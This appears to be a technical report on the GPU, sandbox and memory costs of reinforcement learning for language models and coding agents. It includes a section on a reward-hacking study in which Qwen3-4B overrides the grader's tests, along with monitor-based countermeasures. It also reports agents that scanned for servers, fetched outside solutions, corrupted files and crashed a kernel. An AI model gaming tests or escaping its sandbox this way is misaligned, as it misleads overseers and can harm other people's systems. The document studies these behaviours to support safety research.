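If an experiment is meant to support a claim about RLHF in general, GRPO with a reward model and a reference model is a better low-cost substitute for PPO than DPO is. Like PPO, it trains on newly generated responses, scores them with a learned reward model and penalizes drift from the reference model. It needs 160 GB of GPU memory instead of PPO's 288 GB, or 34 GB with LoRA. It costs more than DPO mostly because of the time spent generating responses.

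## Reinforcement learning with long reasoning: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and smaller runs

Generating responses takes even more of the budget when the model reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it from its base model DeepSeek-V3 with GRPO and no supervised stage, and programs scored the answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and its supplement, the run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question:

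10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5.3 million rollouts

It occupied 512 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between GPUs, for about 198 hours:

512 × 198 = 101,000 GPU-hours

DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the cost at $202,000. At this report's working price of $3, the cost is $304,000. Each rollout took about 69 seconds of GPU time, which costs nearly 6 cents at the $3 price.

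DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed, took another 41,000 GPU-hours, plus 5,000 to create its supervised data. That brings the total to $294,000 at DeepSeek's price per GPU-hour, excluding the pretraining of the base model and DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a 30B model.

### Why generation takes most of the time

Reinforcement learning costs far more than supervised training on the same number of tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the cost of Ai2's Olmo 3 models. In the reinforcement learning stage of the 32B reasoning model, the training GPUs processed 18.7 billion tokens. Supervised training on that many tokens would take about 3,300 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed with recomputation, or $10,000. The reinforcement learning stage and a much smaller DPO stage together took 96,561 GPU-hours, or $290,000.

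The number of operations explains little of this difference. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N. Scoring takes almost no GPU time if the grader is an ordinary program, and a reference model, if used, adds 2N. The total is 8N to 10N per token, at most 1.7 times the 6N of supervised training. But a GPU performs the operations for generation far less efficiently than those for training.

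Token generation is limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a GPU can read its own memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second. To generate one token with an 8B model, it has to read all 16 GB of weights, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token takes 0.016 milliseconds at peak speed, so the GPU spends nearly all its time reading memory. In training, all the tokens of a rollout already exist and go through each layer together, so each reading of the weights is used for thousands of tokens.

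Generation software spreads the cost of reading the weights by working on many rollouts at once. The KV cache limits how many fit:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and it usually stores the cache in 16-bit numbers:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 0.33 MB per token

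A rollout of 32,768 tokens needs 10.7 GB. A node of eight H100s has 500 GB left after loading the weights, which is enough for at most 46 rollouts. A batch of 512 rollouts would need 12 nodes.

Long rollouts also slow generation, because the GPU reads the weights once for all rollouts in a batch but must read each rollout's cache separately at every token. Suppose one H100 runs Llama-3.1-8B on 28 rollouts, each at 16,384 tokens. Each pass reads 60 GB of caches plus the weights, 76 GB in total, in 23 milliseconds and produces 28 tokens, or about 1,200 tokens per second. In training, the same GPU would process about 6,200 tokens per second, five times as many. The gap can be wider in practice. Morrison and colleagues report that generation took about eight times as long as the corresponding training step, with rollouts averaging over 10,000 tokens.

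### Waiting for the longest rollout

A batch is complete only when its longest rollout ends. At 23 milliseconds per token, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes nearly 13 minutes, even if most others finish in three. Adding GPUs lets a cluster generate more rollouts at once but does not shorten the longest one, as *DORA* (2026) points out. In the traces used in *BatchGen* (2026), a paper on generation software, the last eight or fewer rollouts took 30 to 80% of the generation time. Splitting the work on these rollouts across idle GPUs and using 8-bit arithmetic together saved only 5 to 10%.

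*TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2026) measured wasted GPU time in training runs on two tasks with 7B and 8B models. GPUs were idle for 13 to 30% of total GPU-hours, and small batches near the end of generation wasted another 3 to 10%. The runs reached only 57 to 83% of the best possible throughput.

DeepSeek reduced the waiting by generating 8,192 rollouts at a time and using them for 16 updates, so the cluster waited for the longest rollout in a batch only 650 times in 10,400 steps. The drawback is that the last of the 16 updates trains the model on rollouts it generated 15 updates earlier.

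### Shared GPUs, separate GPUs and asynchronous training

Generation and training run in turn when they share GPUs. DeepSeek moved each model out of GPU memory when its phase ended to free space for the next. Jacob and colleagues found that such switching took at most 3.6% of GPU time.

Separate groups of GPUs can run generation and training at the same time, but the researcher has to guess how many GPUs to give each. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using 20 nodes for generation and 8 for training a 32B model, and the training nodes still spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. Tülu 3 405B used most of its GPUs for training and only 16 of 256 for generation, because its responses had at most 1,024 tokens.

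In asynchronous training, the generating GPUs keep starting new rollouts without waiting for a batch to finish, and the training GPUs take whichever rollouts are ready. *Miles v0.1* (2026), the report on an open training library, describes this set-up with separate groups of GPUs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a version for shared GPUs, in which training interrupts the unfinished rollouts once enough others have finished. DeepSeek now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning.

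The risk is that rollouts become stale, meaning they were generated by an older version of the model. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that a small delay cannot hide the time the longest rollouts take, while a large one can make training unstable. The best evidence on how much delay is safe comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which tested PipelineRL, a method that sends new weights to the generating GPUs in the middle of a rollout. PipelineRL reached about the same final accuracy as generating in large batches, but with less computation, and it worked best with a maximum lag of eight updates.

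Jacob and colleagues avoid stale rollouts. Their system starts computing gradients on finished rollouts while the last ones are still running, and delays only the weight update. It ran up to 1.36 times as fast as ordinary training on shared GPUs. For measuring when a behaviour first appears in a safety experiment, this approach is better than asynchronous training in one respect, because every rollout in a step comes from the same version of the model.

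Using a separate program for generation can also change the result of training. Because of rounding, the generation and training programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues computed the output layer in 32-bit numbers in both programs, the estimated accuracy ceiling of one recipe rose from 52% to 61%. A researcher who sees training stall should check for this mismatch before concluding that the model cannot learn the task.

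### Length limits and staged training

Limiting rollout length shrinks the KV cache and reduces the time spent waiting for rollouts to finish, but it can also limit the model's accuracy. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens per rollout until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards, and accuracy and response length jumped at the change. Khatri and colleagues compared limits of about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens on an 8B model. The shorter limit gave faster progress at first, but the longer one eventually led to higher accuracy.

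Staged training starts with a short limit and raises it later. Luo, Tan and colleagues used it in 2025 for DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model trained on 40,000 mathematics problems. The model's page, *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, lists the stages:

| Steps | Length limit | A100s | Rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,040 | 8,000 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 1,040–1,520 | 16,000 | 32 | 2,048 |
| after 1,520 | 24,000 | 32 | 2,048 |

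The whole run took 3,800 A100-hours and cost $4,500. Luo and colleagues estimated that copying DeepSeek's settings would have taken at least 70,000 A100-hours, even for a model this small. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%.

Staging accounted for only part of the saving. DeepScaleR started from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning traces from R1. That model could reason at length before DeepScaleR's own reinforcement learning began, so the $4,500 went towards improving an existing ability.

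### What runs of different sizes cost

The next table uses a price of $3 per GPU-hour for every chip, which is too high for the older A100s and too low for H200s and GB200s. ScaleRL is Khatri and colleagues' training recipe. The last row is a safety experiment from *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025).

| Run | Model size | Longest rollout, tokens | GPU | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 |
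|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671B, 37B active | 65,536 | H800 | 101,000 | $304,000 |
| ScaleRL, largest 8B run | 8B | 14,336 | GB200 | 100,000 | $300,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think, with DPO | 32B | 32,768 | H100 | 96,600 | $290,000 |
| ScaleRL, one comparison run | 8B | 14,336 | GB200 | 16,000 | $48,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think, with DPO | 7B | 32,768 | H100 | 10,000 | $30,000 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B | 24,000 | A100 | 3,800 | $11,400 |
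| Reward-hacking experiment | 4B | 1,536 | H200 | 12 | $36 |

R1-Zero and the largest ScaleRL run took about the same number of GPU-hours, although R1-Zero has 84 times as many parameters as the ScaleRL model. R1-Zero uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the ScaleRL run was meant to show how far training could go. At the late-November index price for a B200, the ScaleRL run would cost about $950,000, and the whole study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, at least $3.8 million.

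The largest companies now spend far more than these budgets. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes about four weeks of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,500 GB300s, with more than 100 million rollouts. That is about 7 million GPU-hours, or $77 million at the November price of a B300. The run used between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs to generate rollouts for each GPU used for training.

Smaller groups can still do useful work for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) taught an 8B model to reason in Cantonese. Reinforcement learning took 441 GPU-hours ($1,323), compared with 47 for supervised fine-tuning and 14 for DPO. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* estimates, by scaling up from 100-step runs, that GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B takes 152 GPU-hours on one H200 node. That costs $455 at the working price and about $1,040 at the H200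 index price. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a 4B model trained on 32 H100s for about two days, which costs $4,600.

Reinforcement learning can take less compute than supervised fine-tuning. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the released reinforcement learning run took 763 GPU-hours for 40 steps, while supervised fine-tuning took about 17,205 GPU-hours. Compute depends more on the number and length of the rollouts than on which method is used.

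A researcher with a fixed number of rollouts also has to decide how to divide them among problems, rollouts per problem and training steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 H200-hours to study this with models of 4B to 8B. Few rollouts per problem worked best for small budgets. With larger budgets, more rollouts per problem helped, up to a limit that depended on the model and the problems.

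All these prices are for successful runs only. Morrison and colleagues found that trial runs, failures and comparisons used 91 to 93% of all GPU-hours in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. At that rate, development costs at least ten times as much as the final run.

### Reward hacking in a 4B model

Wong, Engels and Nanda wanted a cheap setting in which a model learns to reward-hack without being told to. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a practice website. The grader checked each solution by calling a function named run_tests(). If the model's answer defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real tests. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not this flaw.

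Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. After 200 steps, it passed only the fake tests it had written on about 79% of evaluation problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but still replaced the tests. A model trained without the loophole hacked in about 0% of cases.

Wong and colleagues kept the experiment small by using LoRA at rank 32, turning off the model's reasoning mode and limiting responses to 1,536 tokens. Each step used 256 rollouts, and a full run used 51,200. A run took about three hours on four H200s, so each rollout needed 0.8 seconds of GPU time, compared with 69 seconds for R1-Zero. Some runs used a fifth GPU to record the model's internal activations, and each of these took 3.5 hours and cost about $60, or $3.43 per GPU-hour. The same run would cost $120 at the index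 price of November 2026.

One way they tried to prevent the hacking was to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor flagged a response. Hacking stayed near 0% with a perfect monitor but averaged 15% with a monitor that was right 90% of the time, because hacking rose sharply in one of the three runs. Most runs either avoided hacking completely or ended with a lot of it, so a single run per condition could easily have been misleading.

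The whole study cost much more than one run. Manifund's *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, a funding request, lists $7,025 for GPU rental and $884 for a commercial model that served as a monitor, for a total of $7,909. The rental alone would pay for 117 runs at $60. In a comment on the same page, Michael Clark, who used the code, says the result replicates. A follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, adds two environments outside programming, including a medical chat in which the model can raise its score through flattery.

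### Behaviour that appears late in training

Some behaviour appears only after far more training than this. R1-Zero almost never used the word "wait" to interrupt its own reasoning early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more often after step 8,000. If every step had used the same GPU time, reaching step 8,000 would have taken 78,000 GPU-hours and cost $234,000. The true figures are probably lower, because early rollouts were shorter. DeepSeek raised the length limit at about the same time, at step 8,200, and reports only one such run, so the timing may differ for other models.

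Reward hacking can also depend on how long training lasts. When DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage. A shorter experiment with the same reward model might have ended before the harm was visible.

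One reason that small runs miss such behaviour is simple chance. Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after the model has produced it. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09%, 51,200 rollouts would contain about 46 hacks or attempts even if training didn't change the rate, which gives the method plenty to reinforce. A behaviour that appears on average once in a million rollouts has a 5% chance of appearing at least once in 51,200 rollouts and a 99.5% chance in R1-Zero's 5.3 million. Training also changes these rates, and a behaviour may become likely only after the model has learned something else. A small run in which nothing bad happens is therefore weak evidence about a long one.

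Extrapolation helps with average accuracy. Khatri and colleagues describe accuracy R after C GPU-hours with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the point at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run closely predicted the next 50,000. But they left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because early training follows a different pattern. Most of the affordable runs described above would end before the useful part of the curve begins. Some methods that looked better at small budgets also turned out worse at large ones. And a smooth curve for average accuracy gives no warning of a new behaviour that has little effect on the score.

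Researchers with small budgets can make a behaviour appear sooner:

- **Hints in the prompt.** *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes runs of only 24 steps in which the system prompt told the model about the available hacks. At this length, the researchers could afford four or five runs per condition.
- **Examples in earlier training.** Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that if 1% of the supervised examples contained reward hacking, the model learned it, and reinforcement learning then made it more common.
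- **A more suitable model.** In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. After supervised training on some hacks, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried the habit over to new ones much more readily. EleutherAI's result also shows how much Wong and colleagues' quick success with Qwen3-4B depended on their particular loophole.

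Hints and planted examples limit the conclusions a study can support. If the prompt reveals the hack, the experiment can show what else changes once a model starts hacking, or whether a monitor catches it, but not whether the model would have found the hack by itself or how long that would have taken. A researcher who needs a model with the effects of long training can start from one that a company has already trained at length and released. This costs nothing beyond the download, but researchers outside the company can't observe how the behaviour emerged unless the company also published checkpoints from during training.

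## Reinforcement learning for software agents: DeepSWE

In most of the runs described so far, the model wrote one answer and a program graded it. A software agent takes many actions in a row, such as reading files, editing code and running commands, so every rollout also needs a small computer of its own. DeepSWE, a coding agent from the research group Agentica and the cloud company Together AI, is a well-documented open example. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes how the team trained Qwen3-32B with a variant of GRPO on 4,500 tasks from real software projects. The run used 64 H100s for six days:

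64 × 6 × 24 = 9,216 GPU-hours, or $27,648

The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, rose from 23% to 42% in 200 steps. Each step used 512 rollouts, 8 for each of 64 tasks. If the 200 steps took the full six days, each of the 102,400 rollouts used 324 seconds of GPU time and cost 27 cents. The single-turn reward-hacking runs with Qwen3-4B used 0.8 seconds per rollout.

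The 9,216 GPU-hours cover only the successful run. The team also fine-tuned four versions of the model on transcripts from Claude and tried reinforcement learning on each, but none had improved after 100 steps. If each step took as many GPU-hours as a step in the final run, these four runs together used twice as many GPU-hours as the final run. Training on two other task collections gave little improvement, often because the model failed every attempt at a task, which gives GRPO no training signal.

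### One episode from start to finish

An episode begins with a container, which has its own files and processes but shares the host machine's operating system kernel. The container starts from an image, a stored copy of the project and all the software it needs. Every DeepSWE task had its own image, so training needs **disk space and network traffic** for thousands of images. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, report a size of 6.0 GB for the Python images they sampled. At that size, 4,500 images would fill 27 TB, or less if they share files. Downloading an image for every rollout would transfer 614 TB.

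Together AI avoided most of these downloads by storing the images in advance on worker machines, each with about 200 CPU cores and more than 6 TB of fast disk. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long Amazon's sandbox service took to create a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent works. The median was 17.4 seconds when the machine had to fetch the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy.

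The agent then works for many turns. Its container keeps CPU and memory reserved throughout, although it spends most of that time waiting for the model. In Amazon's traces, sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their lifetime waiting. In a separate sample, sandboxes used an average of 10.5% of the CPU time and 1.9% of the memory they had reserved.

When the agent submits its changes, the project's tests run. DeepSWE gave a reward of 1 if the selected tests passed within five minutes and 0 otherwise. This limit is shorter than the official SWE-bench limit of 30 minutes, which reduces test time, but a correct solution gets no reward if its tests run too long.

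Many agent tasks, unlike those scored by tests, need a second model to judge the results. If a **judge model** read 20,000 tokens from each of 102,400 rollouts and wrote 500 for each, it would cost about $340 with GPT-OSS-120B and $6,900 with Kimi K3 at the rates in Together AI's *Pricing*. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports a total cost of about $1,700 for training a research agent, including $180 in fees for outside services.

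Running the judge on rented GPUs can cost more than it appears to, because the GPUs may sit mostly idle. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set aside four of 32 GPUs for a 7B judge and used only 7.4% of their capacity. Too little capacity can slow training. In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent that relied on a second model to summarize web pages. Each training step took 2,102 seconds with the summarizer on one H200. Moving the summarizer to an outside service cut that to 592 seconds.

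Finally, the software has to delete the container. If a request times out while the container is starting, the container may start anyway and keep running with no episode using it. Yan and colleagues cancelled 215 requests on OpenSandbox, an open-source sandbox manager, and 191 sandboxes kept running. They had set a lifetime of four hours instead of the default ten minutes. A short maximum lifetime limits the cost of unused containers.

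All of this takes engineering time. DeepSWE used 512 containers per step, and running experiments in parallel brought the total to thousands at once, which crashed Docker, the program that ran them. The team had to move to Kubernetes, which distributes containers across many machines. Amazon's engineers already had Kubernetes but still recorded 41 kinds of operational problems.

### What 512 sandboxes cost

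At the end of November 2026, Together AI charged $0.0446 per hour for each virtual CPU (vCPU) and $0.0149 per hour for each GiB of memory. For 512 sandboxes with 4 vCPUs and 8 GiB each, the cost is:

512 × (4 × $0.0446 + 8 × $0.0149) = $152 per hour

The 64 H100s cost $192 an hour at the working price of $3 per GPU-hour, or $255 at Together AI's on-demand rate of $3.99. DeepSWE's six days of GPU time cost $27,648 at the working price, and keeping all the sandboxes for that time would add $21,900.

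The bill is lower if each sandbox exists only for its own episode. DeepSWE stopped an episode after 20 minutes and the tests after five, so 102,400 rollouts could use at most about 42,700 sandbox-hours, which would cost $12,700. (DeepSWE used its own cluster, so these figures estimate what a hosted service would charge for the same work.)

Amazon's sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0% as much as its GPUs at Amazon's list price of about $20 per B200-hour, and would cost 4 to 8% as much at the November index price of $9.52. Amazon's runs also used fewer than four sandboxes per GPU, compared with eight in the DeepSWE example, and each sandbox had two vCPUs instead of four. A small group that rents cheap GPUs and hosted sandboxes can therefore expect to spend a much larger share of its budget on sandboxes.

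Since agents use so little CPU time, a researcher can reserve one vCPU instead of four, which lowers the hourly cost of 512 sandboxes from $152 to $84. Cutting memory is riskier. Yan and colleagues checked 2,401 tasks and found 22 whose correct solutions ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB. CPU limits also changed the test results of a few tasks, so a researcher should check that known solutions still pass at the smaller size before training.

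### Slow environments and idle GPUs

GPU time lost to slow environments can cost more than the sandboxes do. If the model generates for 5 seconds per turn and the tool runs for 10, a GPU that handles one episode at a time is busy only a third of the time. Training software therefore runs many episodes at once, as *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes, so the GPU can generate text for some while tools run for others.

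Much of this benefit disappears if every episode has to wait for the slowest tool before the next turn. Gao and colleagues tested this with artificial tool delays that averaged 10 seconds. Letting each episode continue independently made training 1.23 times as fast when the delays had a standard deviation of 1 second, and 2.27 times as fast when the standard deviation was 10 seconds.

Starting the environments also takes time. Gao and colleagues trained an 8B model on software tasks with 32 H800s. A normal step took 366 seconds:

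| Part of the step | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 54% |
| Training | 23% |
| Starting environments | 15% |
| Other work | 8% |

When some environments failed to start properly, the average step took 513 seconds. This happened in about one in ten production steps until an image cache raised the success rate above 99.99%. If start-up had also taken 15% of DeepSWE's time, it would have wasted about $4,100 of GPU rent.

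Cao and colleagues reduced this waste by starting some environments and running tests on finished episodes while other episodes were generating text. This made generation 1.55 times as fast and kept GPU use at around 90%. Like DeepSWE, their model SA-SWE-32B started from Qwen3-32B, but its training took only 4,601 H100-hours. When tested with the same simple tools, it solved 39.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for DeepSWE. Better scheduling was only one reason training took less GPU time, because SA-SWE-32B also trained with a better code-search tool and for only 125 steps.

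Asynchronous training can further increase GPU use, but it makes some rollouts stale. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reports that GPU use on tasks with many tool calls averaged 45.2% with the verl library and 93.2% with an asynchronous system.

Faster sandboxes cannot remove all the waiting. At Amazon, the training GPUs sat idle waiting for data during 65 to 78% of each step. They made up half of all the GPUs, so about a third of total GPU time was wasted. Waiting for a sandbox took up at most 0.9% of step time when starting an episode and about 5 to 7% when running the tests. Preparing test sandboxes in advance cut the wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but it also raised the run's reserved CPU time to about 2.5 times the original amount and did not clearly speed up training after the first step.

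### Production systems in 2026

Amazon's service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs between 3 and 17 October 2026. The runs used 21,407 B200-hours in total and up to 432 GPUs at once. In the campaign with the most sandboxes, only 69.5% of attempts to start an episode got a sandbox, mainly because 12 of the campaign's 39 runs hit failures in shared cluster services and kept retrying.

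DeepSeek's system is far larger. One unit has nearly 160 CPU machines with a total of 30,000 cores and about 250 TB of memory. It creates about 3 million sandboxes a day and has reached about 380,000 at once, or roughly 13 per core. Cores can be shared this way because about 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they request. Customers of a hosted service pay for all the capacity they reserve, so DeepSeek probably pays much less per sandbox.

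Huang and colleagues also found that programs read only 4 to 13% of the data in the sampled images. Loading data when a program first reads it, instead of copying whole images, cut the time for a test with 8,192 containers from over 60 minutes to about 35. A small group can get a similar benefit by choosing a few hundred tasks whose images all fit on its machines.

### A budget for a safety experiment

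Most safety studies can use smaller models and fewer tasks than DeepSWE. The costs in the table assume $3 for every GPU-hour and exclude sandboxes. That price is too low for B200s. At the November index price, the Amazon average would be about $1,670.

| Run | Model | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | 9,216 (H100) | $27,600 |
| SA-SWE-32B | Qwen3-32B | 4,601 (H100) | $13,800 |
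| Amazon, average of 122 runs | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 175 (B200) | $530 |
| One-node study | Qwen3.5-9B | 168–401 (MI355X) | $500–$1,200 |

The last row comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), which reports full fine-tuning on a node of eight AMD GPUs, with up to 80 tool calls per episode. A safety group could afford several runs of this size.

If the researcher needs only a capable agent and not the reinforcement learning process itself, supervised fine-tuning is cheaper. *SERA* (2026) reports matching DeepSWE's performance with 960 H100-hours, including generating the training data. That costs $2,880 at the working price of $3 per H100-hour.

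Infrastructure can also change the result of an experiment. Yan and colleagues compared an old and a new way of running the tests in six pairs of training runs. Runs using the new method scored 2.3 percentage points lower on tasks outside the training set, although the evidence for a real difference was borderline and the new method also excluded three training tasks. Researchers running a safety study could mistake a gap of this size for the effect of their intervention. All conditions should therefore use the same images, time limits and sandbox sizes, and run at the same time if they share a cluster.

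DeepSWE excluded episodes that ran out of time, turns or context from the loss, which helped prevent training from collapsing. Like length limits on transcripts, this rule can remove more deceptive episodes than honest ones, so researchers should report how many episodes were excluded from each condition.

### Keeping agents off the live internet

DeepSeek's agents often looked for answers outside their tasks. They scanned for reachable servers, fetched GitHub code through a mirror for Go packages, and installed newer versions of software that might already contain the solution. Cao and colleagues saw a search agent find benchmark answers on public websites, so they blocked those sites. Rewarding such episodes trains the agent to find existing answers. In a safety study, an agent trained to misbehave could also harm other people's systems.

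Blocking traffic takes little computing time. On Amazon's service, network restrictions raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. Over 102,400 rollouts, that adds 43 sandbox-hours, or $13 at Together AI's rates.

Preparing the tasks takes more work, because some tests need the internet. Of the 500 correct solutions in SWE-bench Verified, 11 got different test results when Amazon blocked outgoing traffic. Before training, the researcher should check under the same restrictions that each known solution passes its tests and that the unchanged project fails them. This check took Amazon 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. At that rate, checking DeepSWE's 4,500 tasks would cost $80 to $190. The researcher can then drop the tasks that fail the check or add the missing files to their images.

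The internet block also needs testing. In one check at Amazon, all six sandboxes labelled as having no internet access could still reach the internet because the software that created them had not installed the restrictions.

Containers give weak protection against an agent that attacks its own environment, because they share a kernel with the host. One DeepSeek agent crashed the kernel with an ordinary file search. Another corrupted a file system while trying to read protected files. Studies of hacking or sabotage should use microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels. DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine, so microVMs may need about four times as much hardware.

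### When simulated tools are enough

A simulated tool returns prepared or generated output without acting on a real system. It works well if the experiment measures the agent's choice and the reward does not depend on real consequences. For example, in a study of whether an agent will email confidential files to a competitor, the email tool only has to record the message and report it as sent.

Simulation works badly if the reward depends on whether code runs, or if the study is about loopholes that nobody planned. The DeepSeek agent that corrupted the file system used an obscure command that swaps the contents of two files. A simulator would probably not have included that command. An agent trained in a simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, which is weak evidence of how it would behave with real tools.

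Simulating tools with a language model is not always cheap either. For 102,400 episodes with 25 tool calls each, GPT-OSS-120B would cost about $1,200 at Together AI's rates if it read 2,000 tokens and wrote 300 per call. The cost would rise to $6,600 if it had to read 16,000 tokens of history per call to stay consistent. Real sandboxes with one vCPU and 8 GiB would cost at most $7,000 under DeepSWE's time limits, and their files stay consistent automatically.

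For search and browser agents, a local copy of real material is often a better compromise. BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark that Cao and colleagues used, has a fixed collection of documents, so results don't change with the web and there are no search fees. WebArena provides working copies of websites. Each copy can take about 2 GiB of memory and 6.6 GiB of disk, but *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) reports cutting this to 0.45 GiB of memory and 13 MiB of disk by reusing environments that are already running. This also more than doubled the number of environments the system could process per second.

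## Mixture-of-experts models, from Qwen3-30B-A3B to a trillion parameters

Most of the strongest open-weight models are now mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, whereas dense models such as Llama 3.1 use all of them. MoE models need little computation for their size, but they take as much memory as a dense model with the same number of parameters. Reinforcement learning on them can also collapse for a reason that doesn't arise in dense models.

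### How routing works

Each layer of a dense model has one feed-forward block. An MoE layer has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router, which is a small matrix that gives every expert a score s for each token. The layer runs only the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is its weight, and both sums cover only the K chosen experts.

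Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs 8 experts per token. An expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 × 768, or 4.72 million parameters, so the experts together have

4.72 million × 128 × 48 = 29.0 billion parameters

out of the model's 30.5 billion. One token uses 1.8 billion of the expert parameters. Attention and the vocabulary matrices bring the active total to 3.3 billion.

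### Total parameters set the memory, active parameters the computation

The model may use any expert for the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory, but it runs only the ones it selects. The table assumes 16 bytes per parameter for full fine-tuning, excluding activations, and six operations per active parameter for each training token.

| Model | Total | Active | 16-bit weights | Full fine-tuning | H100s | Operations per token |
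|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 3.3B | 61 GB | 488 GB | 7 | 20 billion |
| Qwen3-32B, dense | 32.8B | 32.8B | 66 GB | 525 GB | 7 | 197 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 5.1B | 234 GB | 1,872 GB | 24 | 31 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B, dense | 405B | 405B | 810 GB | 6,480 GB | 81 | 2,430 billion |
| Inkling | 975B | 41B | 1,950 GB | 15,600 GB | 195 | 246 billion |

Fine-tuning Inkling takes a lot of memory but can take little compute. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced the model in July as a base for fine-tuning. Its weights alone fill 25 H100s, and full fine-tuning would take at least 25 nodes, at $600 an hour. Training on 10 million tokens, at 40% of peak speed with recomputation, would take 2.3 GPU-hours, or $7 of compute. Renting the cluster for four hours would cost $2,400, almost all of it for memory.

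Training Inkling with LoRA takes about 2.1 TB of GPU memory. That fits on four H100 nodes for $96 an hour, or on one B300 node for about $87 an hour, which leaves 200 GB for activations. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists a 4-bit version that takes 600 GB.

Newer models can be even sparser. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. It needs about half as much computation per token as a dense 32B model but 18 times as much memory for its weights.

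OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the largest model in the table that a researcher can hope to train on one H100. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, reports that training the smaller gpt-oss-20b takes 12.8 GB with 4-bit weights. Scaling by parameter count gives 72 GB for gpt-oss-120b, though the true figure is probably somewhat lower because the vocabulary matrices are the same size in both models. The smallest set-up is therefore one H100 at $3 an hour, with short examples and low-rank adapters. Reinforcement learning also needs room for the KV cache, so two H100s are a more realistic minimum for it. LoRA on 16-bit weights takes four H100s.

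### Expert parallelism and slow steps

Sharding alone doesn't work well for the largest MoE models, because each GPU still has to collect a whole layer before using it. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* works this out for a model of 800 billion parameters and 78 layers with 32-bit weights:

800 billion × 4 bytes / 78 = 41 GB per layer

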